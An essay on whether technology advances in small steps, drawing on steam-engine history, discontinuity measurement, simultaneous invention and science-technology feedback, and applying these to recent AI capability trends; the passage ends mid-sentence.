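# Whether technology develops gradually alongside its science, and whether AI still does

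## What counts as incremental progress

Historians of technology often describe it as growing by small improvements. Engineers gradually change designs that already work, so each new device has precedents, which are the earlier devices, methods or models it was derived from. On the same account, practitioners share much of what they learn, and science explains part of it. Science is part of propositional knowledge, which covers how the world works and why a technique succeeds. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to carry out the technique, as a potter can fire glazes for a lifetime without knowing any of the chemistry. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs acquire abilities from data instead of from rules that programmers write, has moved fast enough in the 2020s to put the historians' description in doubt.

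Gradual development gives people time to watch a technology, build safety measures and adapt their rules before they rely on it heavily. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes this for AI, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that sudden gains leave less time for safeguards. But gradual progress doesn't guarantee safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that if capability rises faster than control, the gap between them widens even if both change smoothly.

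The word "incremental" covers four separate questions: how large the steps are, whether each step has precedents, whether the people who know how the technology works share that knowledge, and whether science can explain at the time why it works. An invention can be incremental in one of these senses and not in another.

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. Since 1911, physicists had been finding ones that worked at gradually higher temperatures, but they understood a 1957 theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 they found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and a year later they found a related ceramic that did so above 90 kelvin. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts the 1987 material as a very large step. Yet it had a close precedent in the 1986 ceramic, which was public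 enough to set off a rush of similar discoveries, even though physicists lacked an explanation for them.

The Paris Gun, with which the German army shelled Paris in 1918 from 75 miles away, threw shells about 25 miles high, when the earlier record Grace knows of was about one mile. Ordinary artillery supplied the precedents, and the physics of projectiles was old. But the army dismantled the guns and never gave the Allies the complete one that the Treaty of Versailles required, so outsiders could not be certain what the design could do. A craft can also be practised for decades without a theory. The historian David Edgerton (2008) points out in *Invention* that photography existed long before anyone had a theory of the photographic process, and highly specialised metal-making before metallurgy.

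### Jumps and accelerations

Step size is the easiest of the four to put a number on. The usual method comes from a research group that combs the history of technology for evidence about AI, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets it out. The group's word is "discontinuity"; "jump" is shorter. A jump is a gain on a stated measure far above what its earlier trend predicted, and its size is a number of years of progress at the earlier rate:

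$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{earlier gain per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

Suppose a measure has been rising 10 points a year, and a product released one year after the last one adds 60. Sixty points is six years of progress at the old rate, but only one year has passed, so the jump is five years.

Subtracting the elapsed time means that a measure has not jumped if it stays flat for a century and then rises all at once to the level expected by then. The same applies to a firm that skips a release and returns exactly on trend, even if its new product looks far better than the old one.

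AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress, and large if it equals at least a hundred, so the five-year jump in the example would not make its list. The 2007 gain in computer chess, which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses to illustrate a jump, was about the same size and would not make the list either. These thresholds suit records that run for centuries, but they are probably too coarse for language models, whose usable record covers only a few years and where five years of progress at once would be a very big event.

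Calculating the "earlier gain per year" takes a good deal of judgement. The group's researchers decide which stretch of the record counts as the current trend and whether it is a straight line or an exponential curve, then take the average rate between its first and last points. They keep the old rate after a single surprising gain but start a new trend after two in a row. They leave out points that have fewer than two earlier points for comparison, and points where they suspect earlier data are missing. They treat firsts of their kind separately, because the first scooter ever made, for example, would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of scooters. Almost any new point looks surprising against an irregular trend, so AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses "robust" only for a jump that a researcher judges to be a clear break from a well-formed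 trend.

An acceleration is a lasting increase in the rate of progress, and it can happen with or without a jump. If the same measure goes from rising 10 points a year to rising 20, and stays at that rate, the formula gives a jump of one year in the first year. Most records are too noisy for a jump that small to be detected. The table compares total gains, in points, from the year of the change.

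| Years after the change | Old trend | Jump of five years, then the old rate | Acceleration to 20 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 70 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 150 | 200 |

The two paths meet at year five. The jump put the measure 50 points above its old trend and left it there, while the acceleration moves it another 10 points above that trend every year. An observer would have noticed the jump at once but might have mistaken the start of the acceleration for one good year.

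Some writers on AI classify progress differently. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls progress discontinuous if the level of capability or its rate of change jumps suddenly, so an abrupt doubling of the slope would count, but a single curve that steadily steepens would not, however fast progress became. AI Impacts likewise says that a feedback loop in which each advance speeds up the next is not strictly a discontinuity, though from a human point of view it could amount to much the same thing. The dispute over whether an AI takeoff would be sudden or gradual is partly about this distinction.

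### The choice of scale

Whether a jump occurred, and how big it was, depends on the curve the measure was expected to follow. In the earlier example of a five-year jump, the measure might have climbed from 20 to 100 over the previous eight years before the new product took it to 160. On a linear scale, the earlier rate is 10 points a year and the jump is five years. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes, the earlier growth averages about 22 percent a year. The rise from 100 to 160 then equals 2.3 years of progress, and the jump shrinks to 1.3 years.

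The opposite error is also possible. A measure that doubles every year, from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and 160, grows steadily on a logarithmic scale. Someone who assumed linear growth would calculate an earlier rate of 23 points a year and report the last doubling as a jump of 2.4 years.

These records are clean enough to show which curve to use, but actual records are short and noisy. In ambiguous cases AI Impacts leans toward an exponential, which tends to make jumps in a rising series smaller. Using a curve that is neither linear nor exponential can change the result even more. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace puts it around 400 years ahead of the trend in British warships if that trend is taken to be linear or exponential. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity at a finite date, and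 against that trend the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

### The choice of measure

A machine can also improve suddenly on one measure but not on another. For cotton gins, which take the seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts lists measures including cotton ginned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, worker injuries and the number of gins in use. There is no reason all of these should change together.

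A technology that leaps ahead on one measure often doesn't on others. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, took 16 hours to carry 98 words. That was an enormous gain for short messages, since the fastest ships took over a week, but Grace estimates that messages longer than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per unit of weight than earlier explosives but were not clearly cheaper for the same effect. AI Impacts offers a reason to expect this pattern. If crossing a technical threshold would be very valuable, people will spend heavily to cross it, and the expense offsets much of the gain in value. The group admits that this argument is theoretical, with little evidence besides the nuclear case.

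Small steps can also produce a jump when they cross a threshold. Aircraft became faster and flew further year by year from 1903, but they had no effect on the record speed for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could finally fly far enough to reach the other side. That single flight raised the record about fourfold. An engineer tracking aircraft range would have seen gradual progress, while a steamship company interested in crossing speed would have seen a sudden change, and both would have been right about the measure they cared about.

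Progress can also be measured by inventions, performance or use. *From innovation to use* (Edgerton, 1999) argues that most English-language historians of technology write about innovation and mistake it for technology as a whole. Edgerton's later chapter adds that even the history of invention is lopsided, because it covers only some of the technologies that later succeeded. A count of famous inventions therefore favours dramatic steps. Use tends to change more slowly. Grace finds that people went on ginning cotton by other methods for at least sixty years after Eli Whitney's gin of 1793.

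### The same questions in machine learning

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large language model. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples; a language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The largest runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. After the model has learned to predict text, developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards successful attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning works most easily when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding.

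A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Benchmark scores also have the problem of scale, because nobody can say whether going from 50 to 60 percent takes the same gain in ability as going from 80 to 90. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* advises readers to check a benchmark's units first. It argues that data on use and economic effects generally mean more, though they are slower to arrive and harder to collect.

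A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly through reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that all the major general-purpose models now get this kind of training.

The arrival of reasoning models appears to have brought both a jump and an acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared several curves on four measures of capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). On three of them, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. One of the three was the time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model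 completes at a stated success rate, and its lines are straight only on a logarithmic scale. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This may be because progress differs between kinds of task, or because there was only one year of data from before reasoning models.

Benchmark scores can reveal an acceleration of this sort fairly quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) simulated scores in a world where capabilities began to grow twice as fast in 2027, and its method detected the change about three months later. That is quick by the standards of ships and bridges, though several frontier models can come out in three months. The scores also don't show whether developers share what they learn, and developers often keep key information proprietary, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026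 warns of expanding capabilities*.

The use of AI models has grown on a different timetable from their capabilities. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish developing models from building products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations learning to work with them. They write that hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched users to a reasoning model automatically, even though many people found its gains in capability disappointing.

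## Case histories: how inventions built on earlier ones

In *The Evolution of Technology*, the historian George Basalla (1988) argued that every new artefact is a modified version of an earlier one. He started from the enormous variety of things that people make. On his account, people modify existing things for many reasons, including play and fantasy as well as profit. Society then reproduces some of the novelties and drops the others, for economic, military or cultural reasons. The scheme resembles Darwin's theory of evolution, except that people supply the variations and do much of the selecting on purpose.

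Basalla argued against the popular belief that a few geniuses, such as Eli Whitney, Thomas Edison and the Wright brothers, built machines that owed little or nothing to the past. He also disagreed with historians who thought technology goes through sudden revolutions like those in science.

In the 1920s and 1930s, the American sociologists William Ogburn and S. C. Gilfillan thought that technology was entirely continuous. They saw an important invention as a long accumulation of small details, and thought it hardly mattered who added each one because somebody else would soon have done so. Basalla agreed that technology was continuous but gave individual inventors a larger role. He thought an inventor could have an insight that nobody else was about to have, as long as it was about how to change an existing thing.

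### Simultaneous invention

If Ogburn and Gilfillan were right about individuals, different people should often arrive at the same invention independently. In one famous example, Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 cases in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton later found 261. Merton concluded, as the historian John Hedley Brooke explains, that simultaneous discovery is the rule. Where a discovery had only one discoverer, Merton thought somebody else would have made it if the first person hadn't. That may be true, but it means no number of lone discoverers could count as evidence against the theory.

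A list of inventions that several people made independently also can't show how common such cases are, because nobody has listed the inventions that only one person came up with. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, uses more complete evidence and finds that duplication is rare. In a 1966 survey, 63 percent of scientists said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but the chance for any given project was only about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they work out, independent teams duplicated 2.9 percent of them. The American patent office used to hold a special proceeding when two applicants seemed to have invented the same thing, and its decisions from 1998 to 2014 amount to about 0.02 percent of successful applications. Clancy also estimates that later inventors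 reinvent at most 8 percent of patented inventions within a decade, though he puts little weight on the number.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), the writer Brian Potter took about 190 major inventions from a Wikipedia timeline covering 1800 to 1970 and searched for independent attempts at each. He found some for 105 of them, and for 72 of these more than one inventor succeeded or came close. It is difficult to judge whether two inventors were really independent. Thomas Hancock, for example, began work on vulcanised rubber only after getting hold of a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Even so, the rate is far higher than any in Clancy's data, though well short of the legal scholar Mark Lemley's claim, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, that two or more teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time.

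Clancy attributes the gap to valuable problems attracting more people. Papers on protein structures that more than one team had solved drew 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Over time, more competition makes an inventor much more replaceable. If there is a 2.5 percent chance each year that somebody else will publish a given idea, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is about 60 percent. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, it falls to 12 percent. Ogburn's view therefore seems about right for ideas that people could see would be important, but probably wrong for ordinary ones.

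Simultaneous invention is good evidence that inventors work from the same precedents, but not that they take small steps. The Wikipedia timeline includes only inventions that its editors considered "nonincremental", yet more than half of those in Potter's sample had several people working on them. In the 1930s, Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently invented the jet engine, which is among the strongest candidates for a radical break.

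Precedents also don't guarantee that anyone will use them. In *Natural History and Economic History*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2000) gives the example of anaesthetics. Chemists first made ether in 1540, and Humphry Davy suggested in 1799 that laughing gas might be useful in surgery. But surgeons kept operating on conscious patients until 1842, when an American doctor removed a boy's toe under ether. Within five years, two dentists and a Scottish gynaecologist had begun using ether, laughing gas and chloroform on their patients. Ogburn's theory fits this cluster of introductions but not the long delay before it.

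### The steam engine

Steam engines allow a closer look at one line of descent, because engineers measured their performance in the same way for more than a century. The measure was called duty:

$$\text{duty} = \frac{\text{pounds of water raised} \times \text{height in feet}}{\text{bushels of coal burned}}$$

An engine with a duty of 10 million could raise 100,000 pounds of water 100 feet on one 84-pound bushel of coal.

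Ralph Gomory, then head of research at IBM, traces the steam engine back to the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens in *Technology Development* (1983). In about 1680, Huygens tried to drive out the air beneath a piston by exploding gunpowder, so that the weight of the atmosphere would push the piston down, but residue from the explosion spoiled the vacuum. His assistant Denis Papin used steam instead, which leaves a vacuum when it cools and condenses, and had a small model working by about 1690. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 worked the same way at full size, with a spray of cold water to condense the steam.

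The duties below are in millions. The other set of figures comes from the economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001), and the two sets differ somewhat on Watt.

| Engines | Nuvolari | Gomory |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's, from 1712 | – | about 4 |
| Smeaton's, around 1770 | 7 to 10 | 7 to 12 |
| Watt's | 18, later 26 | 24 to 35 |
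| Average in Cornwall | 28 in 1821, over 50 by 1844 | – |
| Best engines after 1800 | 47 in 1821, over 100 by 1844 | nearly 100 by 1830 |

The engine's duty rose about 25-fold in 130 years. At first it did less work for the money than horses, whose equivalent duty Gomory puts at between 14 and 24 million. The engine survived because coal mines flooded and had plenty of cheap fuel.

John Smeaton roughly doubled the engine's duty without changing its operating principle. He built a small model and varied one component at a time until he found the best combination, and he knew how to bore cylinders more accurately. Before him, even the best mechanics left a gap around the piston wide enough for a worn sixpence.

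James Watt's contribution is harder to classify. Newcomen's engine wasted fuel because each stroke heated the cylinder and then cooled it again. Watt kept the cylinder hot by adding a separate vessel in which the steam could condense. His first engines had a duty of 18 million, compared with the 9.45 million Smeaton had reached in 1772. If Newcomen's first engines managed 4 million, duty had been growing at about 1.4 percent a year, and at that rate the gain from Smeaton to Watt would have taken 45 years instead of about five. By AI Impacts' method that is a jump of some 40 years, although the estimate is crude because it mixes two sources and uses only two earlier points. Yet Watt's invention had an unusually close precedent. He was an instrument maker, and he thought of the condenser while trying to repair a model Newcomen engine.

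The improvements after 1811 were much smaller and far more numerous. Cornish engineers raised the steam pressure and cut off the supply earlier in each stroke, so that the steam already in the cylinder did more of the work by expanding. They also enlarged the boilers, reworked the pumps and stopped heat from escaping. The engineer William Pole wrote in 1844 that these changes had happened so gradually that it was hard to say when, how or by whom they were made. Together, they doubled the duty of the best engines in 23 years, about as large a gain as the one from Smeaton to Watt.

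### Published reports and collective invention

Cornwall's copper and tin mines had to bring their coal from Wales by sea, so their owners had good reason to want efficient engines. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton put up 49 pumping engines there between 1777 and 1801 and charged a third of what each one saved in fuel. Their patent, which Parliament had extended to 1800, was broad enough to block most rival designs. They refused to license it and obstructed Jonathan Hornblower's attempts to develop a two-cylinder engine.

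When the patent expired, the mines stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt, but the mines' engines didn't improve. The owners were content to be free of the payments and neglected maintenance for a decade. In 1811 a group of mine managers began to publish a monthly report on the design, operation and duty of each engine. They hoped that engineers would copy the best designs and compete to beat them. The report, which became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter* after its first editor, ran until 1904.

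In 1983 the economist Robert Allen gave the name "collective invention" to a situation in which competing firms share technical information and each makes small improvements to a common design. His example was the iron industry of Cleveland in northern England between 1850 and 1875. Firms there told their rivals how they had built their blast furnaces and how well the furnaces ran, and over the years they became taller and hotter and used less fuel.

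Nuvolari gives several reasons why the Cornish were willing to share. Thermodynamics didn't yet exist, so engineers could best predict a new engine's performance by extrapolating from existing ones, and the more engines they could compare, the better. Investors usually owned shares in several mines and cared about the average engine in the district. The mines hired engineers one job at a time, so a high published duty was good advertising. People also remembered what Watt's monopoly had been like. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents granted between 1750 and 1852, and eight of those date from before the reports began.

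It is less clear how much the reports contributed to the improvement. Nuvolari credits them with a marked acceleration, but Richard Trevithick introduced his high-pressure engine at almost the same time and left others free to copy it. Duty also rose fastest while copper mining was booming and the mines were buying new engines, and it declined slowly after the 1850s even though the reports continued. Cornwall had good information, a better design and plenty of money at once, and evidence from a single district isn't enough to tell which of these mattered most.

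Published results also didn't persuade everybody. In *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009) find that high-pressure engines, which carried a greater risk of boiler explosions, were not widely adopted in Britain even though people discussed their fuel savings widely from the start.

### The case for leaps

A record of duty can't show how large a step Newcomen's engine was, because no earlier working engine of the kind existed to compare it with. The Cornish Mining World Heritage Site's *Engineers and inventors* calls it "a radically new method of working". Any lineage that begins with the first successful device leaves out the step from having no such device to having one, so it will look more gradual than the full history.

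In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), Mokyr distinguishes macroinventions, which embody a radical new idea without clear precedent, from microinventions, which improve, adapt or cheapen a technique already in use. He thinks microinventions account for most gains in productivity, but that they run into diminishing returns unless a macroinvention occasionally gives engineers something new to improve. If he's right, a historian could find a precedent for every improvement to a technique and still miss the macroinvention that made those improvements possible.

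The jet engine is the usual example of a step that small improvements would not have produced. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), Edward Constant points out that aircraft with piston engines and propellers were still improving in the 1930s. Engineers who were only refining propellers had no reason to abandon them, but a few others did because aerodynamic theory implied that propellers would work badly near the speed of sound, which no aircraft had yet approached. Constant calls this a presumptive anomaly, a failure that science predicts before anyone has experienced it. But he also traces the long history of turbines and compressors from which the jet engine's inventors borrowed, and he regards technology in general as a process of variation and selection.

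The economist Brian Arthur, in *The structure of invention* (2007), thinks that variation and selection can explain improvements but not radical inventions. He defines a radical invention as one that achieves a purpose through a new base principle, the central idea of how to use some natural effect. Before radar, people detected distant aircraft by listening for their engines, whereas radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes. Arthur writes that radar certainly did not emerge from random variation of the radio circuits of the 1930s. Propellers and turbojets also move an aircraft by different principles. Watt's steam engine had a new component but used the same principle as Newcomen's, so Arthur counts it as an improvement.

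That objection is a good one against theories in which variations are random, but Basalla's is not one of them. Mokyr argues that evolutionary theories in general don't need random variation, because selection can still sort out the results when inventors search in a promising direction. Arthur agrees that inventors build new technologies by combining existing ones. A turbojet consists of an intake, a compressor, a combustion system, a turbine and an exhaust, and each of these is a technology with parts of its own. The remaining dispute is over whether to trace a technology's ancestry through its parts or through its principle. The turbojet has many ancestors if we trace its parts, but hardly any among aircraft engines if we trace its principle.

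Gomory counts an invention as a breakthrough if it brings in knowledge from a quite different field. The atomic bomb qualifies because it came from nuclear physics, not the study of explosives. He thinks the microprocessor doesn't qualify, because engineers were fitting more circuitry on a chip every year and could have foreseen when a whole processor would fit. An advantage of this test is that it doesn't require deciding how new an idea feels.

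The economist Arthur Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, attacks a mathematical version of gradualism, the theory of the adjacent possible. The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised it, and Roger Koppl and colleagues applied it to technology in 2023. They assume that people create new goods by modifying or combining existing ones:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + P \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i \binom{M_{t-1}}{i}$$

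Here *M* is the number of kinds of goods, α<sub>i</sub> is the share of combinations of *i* goods that are plausible, and *P* is the chance that a plausible combination yields something valuable in a given period. With the values that Koppl and colleagues chose, an economy with 10 kinds of goods gains a new one about every 1,250 periods, while an economy with 100 gains more than four every period. The number of kinds therefore stagnates for a very long time and then explodes, and Koppl and colleagues conclude that the Industrial Revolution was inevitable.

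Diamond replies that they picked the values to produce that shape, so the good fit proves little. They also exclude combinations of more than four goods, although even a pencil has five basic components. His best counterexample is Korea, where North and South had the same technologies to build on in 1945 but their economies have since diverged enormously. Precedents alone evidently don't determine what people invent or put to use.

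Diamond's case for leaps by individuals is weaker. One of his heroes is George Stephenson, whom he considers the person most responsible for the locomotive. He quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter's remark that no number of mail coaches will ever add up to a railway. That is true of coaches, but Stephenson learned from an earlier engine, a mine's pumping engine that he worked on as a young man and took apart in his free time. Another of his heroes is the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who raised money for a new road and campaigned for a canal because his improved wares were liable to break on the rough roads of the 1760s. Wedgwood's persistence clearly mattered to his business, but roads and canals had precedents too. Diamond shows that determined people can change what gets built and when, which Basalla never denied.

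### What would count against continuity

Diamond chose his cases from the lives of remarkable people, and historians on the other side also selected theirs. Edgerton's complaint that histories of invention cover only some of the successes applies to both. He mentions an electric lamp that the German chemist Walther Nernst invented around 1900. It used a material that conducted electricity once it was hot, and its owner could start it with a match. General Electric took the threat from this radically different design seriously, but the lamp had only modest success, and a history of successful bulbs could easily leave it out. If radical designs fail more often than cautious ones, a history of successes will make technology look more gradual than it was. The fame of dramatic inventions has the opposite effect, and nobody knows how large either effect is.

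A more basic difficulty is that almost any invention has a precedent if it is described generally enough. A turbojet and a windmill both have blades that turn in a moving stream of air. Gomory considers the transistor a true breakthrough because it brought solid-state physics into a field that had used vacuum tubes, but Edgerton points out that solid-state devices existed before solid-state physics did. Whether the transistor had a precedent depends on how a historian describes it, and a historian who can choose the description afterwards will almost always find a precedent.

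In his survey, Potter counts an earlier idea only if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. This rule includes Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a device like the transistor but would exclude a mere wish for a solid-state amplifier. However, Potter judges that Bell Labs invented its transistor independently, and the earlier patent came to light only when the company filed its own in 1948. To show that a device descends from an earlier one it resembles, a historian also needs evidence that the inventor knew about the earlier one, as there is for Watt and the Newcomen engine.

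Those two rules make Basalla's claim of continuity testable. A researcher would draw a sample of inventions without regard to fame or success, perhaps from workshop records or patent files, and decide in advance how similar a precedent must be. The results would count against continuity if many of the devices worked but shared neither a principle nor their main parts with anything their inventors knew. Of these studies, Potter's survey comes closest to such a test, but it starts from a list of famous successes.

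Radar, the turbojet and the atomic bomb are counterexamples to the stricter claim that every invention is a small change to an earlier device with the same purpose, so rejecting that claim doesn't require a new survey.

We need a different test for the idea that somebody else would soon have made any given discovery. We could separate two groups of researchers and see whether they find the same things. The Cold War came close to doing this for mathematics. Clancy describes how Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely touched, and how Soviet work finally helped Persi Diaconis of Harvard with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Diaconis had already asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. This test is harder to run for inventions than for theorems, because anyone who can buy a machine can take it apart.

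## Texts, patents and experiments: whether science and technology advance together

People can copy a machine, and improve it, without knowing why it works. A family tree of devices therefore doesn't show how much their inventors relied on science. Some writers think that science comes first and technology applies it. Others think that technology comes first and science explains it later, and still others think that each keeps helping the other.

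The view that science leads is called the linear model. The historian Benoît Godin explains in *The Linear Model of Innovation* that, in this model, innovation starts with basic research, continues with applied research and development, and ends with production and diffusion. Writers have used and criticised the model for fifty years but have rarely cited an original source, and its exact origin remains unclear.

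The engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg attacked the linear model in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986). They cite a survey of more than a thousand successful innovations, of which almost three-quarters began with a market need and a quarter with a technical opportunity. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm can start from a customer's complaint and still need new physics to resolve it. Their other examples are better. The shipping container greatly reduced the cost of handling cargo but required only simple changes to ships and docks. Engineers also produce a lot of knowledge that isn't science in the usual sense, for instance by testing aircraft designs in wind tunnels.

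Kline and Rosenberg proposed a "chain-linked" model instead, in which a project can draw on science at any stage but doesn't have to begin with it. The project starts from a possible market and goes through design, testing, redesign, production and sale, and a problem at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. At each stage they first use existing knowledge and turn to new research only if that isn't enough. Industry in turn gives scientists better instruments and new problems to study.

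### Steam and the science of heat

Steam is a good test of these models because relevant science came both before and after the engine. Followers of Aristotle believed that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height. But pumps failed above about 10 metres. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli explained that the weight of the atmosphere pushes water up the pipe and can support it only to a limited height. Otto von Guericke and Robert Boyle then built air pumps and showed how hard the atmosphere presses on a vessel emptied of air.

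Huygens and Papin tried to make atmospheric pressure do useful work. Newcomen, an ironmonger, succeeded about 70 years after Torricelli explained it. Historians don't know how much of the research he had heard about. Still, it is hard to see why anyone would create a vacuum under a piston without knowing that the air above would push it down.

The physics of air pressure explained why the piston moved, but not how much work an engine could get from its coal. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of that in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine. He was trying to understand machines that were already in wide use, and few people read his book for the next ten years. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson turned his ideas into thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, around 1850. In its later form, Carnot's result is that an engine can convert at most this share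 of its heat into work:

$$\text{maximum efficiency} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

The temperatures are in kelvin. If the steam enters at 100°C and condenses at 40°C, the limit is 16 percent. If it enters at 140°C, which takes three to four atmospheres of pressure, the limit rises to 24 percent. This is partly why high-pressure steam saved so much fuel in Cornwall, but the Cornish engineers had learned that it saved fuel by building the engines. Duty had already risen greatly before Carnot published his work, and it doubled again before Clausius and Thomson published theirs.

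Thermodynamics did eventually help engineers. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory to design a more efficient engine, although he had to give up the ideal cycle he first had in mind. Failing pumps had led to a theory of the atmosphere, which helped to produce an engine. That engine led to thermodynamics, which led to Diesel's. Neither one-way model fits this whole sequence, but science and technology hardly moved in step either, since each of the last three stages took about 70 years or more.

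### An experiment on improvement without understanding

The Cornish engineers had spent their lives around steam engines and may have understood more than they could put into a theory. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment with a device that none of the participants knew, a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. The task was to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Placing the weights near the hub lowers the moment of inertia, so the wheel spins up more easily, and a centre of mass in the right place away from the axle gives it a better start.

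Derex and colleagues arranged French students in chains of five. Each student had five attempts and could see the previous student's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Each student then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. In the 14 chains that passed on settings alone, the average speed rose from 124 metres an hour on the first student's last attempt to 146 on the fifth student's. The highest possible speed was about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70 percent of the possible gain. The average score on the prediction test was 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

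In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels didn't improve any faster. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six received one that covered both the moment of inertia and the centre of mass. Students whose theory covered only one of these factors mostly built wheels that fitted it. They learned more about that factor and less about the other than students who received no theory.

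Two later teams disputed the finding that understanding stayed flat. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak and colleagues noticed that "no difference" was one of the three possible answers to every test question but was never correct. Students who expected each answer to be correct equally often might have chosen it a third of the time. Osiurak's team repeated the experiment with new tests that left this answer out, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

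Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version with 90 participants (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They asked each participant to write a theory and graded it from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four participants in each chain, and better theories went with faster wheels. Better scores on the original kind of test did not. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test was flawed because it required participants to compare wheels, when they had practised building them.

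The claim that the students learned nothing about the wheel is therefore doubtful. Still, the chains in Derex's experiment came close to the best possible wheel when hardly anyone could fully explain it. They had the advantage of a simple device and an exact measurement after every attempt, much as Cornish engineers had monthly figures for duty. The experiment also ended when there was little left to improve, so it doesn't show whether people without a good theory eventually get stuck on harder problems.

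### Mokyr's feedback loop

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Joel Mokyr argues that technologies tend to get stuck when people know little about why they work. He says inventions in earlier centuries came in waves that soon died away, such as those that followed the mechanical clock and cast iron. People who know how to use a technique (prescriptive knowledge) but know little about why it works (propositional knowledge) can't easily tell which changes are worth trying, so they find the easy improvements and then progress slows. On his account, growth can last only if each kind of knowledge makes additions to the other more productive. He thinks this began in the eighteenth century, when scientific societies, public lectures and encyclopedias brought scholars and craftsmen into closer contact.

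A scientific theory can help technology advance even if it is wrong. In *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2026), the economist Julius Koschnick gives the example of waterwheels. Early theories of how water drives a wheel were usually wrong, but they gave engineers such as Smeaton specific questions to answer with models and measurements. Traditional wheels captured 30 to 40 percent of the water's energy, and the improved designs captured 60 to 80 percent. The engineers' results also helped mathematicians correct the theory.

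Theory could also do harm. Before Galileo showed in 1638 that a structure's weight grows faster than its strength, builders often enlarged bridges and ships by multiplying every dimension, and some of the larger versions failed. Mokyr therefore expects the exchange between the two kinds of knowledge to have been useless or even damaging at first. Historians can't settle whether this was usually so by citing examples, because they can find some for either side.

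### A test on English titles

Koschnick looked for the change in about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles then averaged about 55 words and served as short summaries. He counted encyclopedias and books on applied physics, astronomy, mathematics and chemistry as propositional knowledge. He counted technical books, works on navigation and scientific instruments, and patents from 1700 on as prescriptive knowledge. These groups contain about 11,000 titles, and he used the rest of the catalogue for comparison.

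A language model trained mostly on old texts turned each title into a list of 768 numbers, so that titles with similar meanings received similar numbers. The historical training matters because a "fire engine" in the eighteenth century was a steam engine. Koschnick then calculated two ratios. The first is a title's innovativeness:

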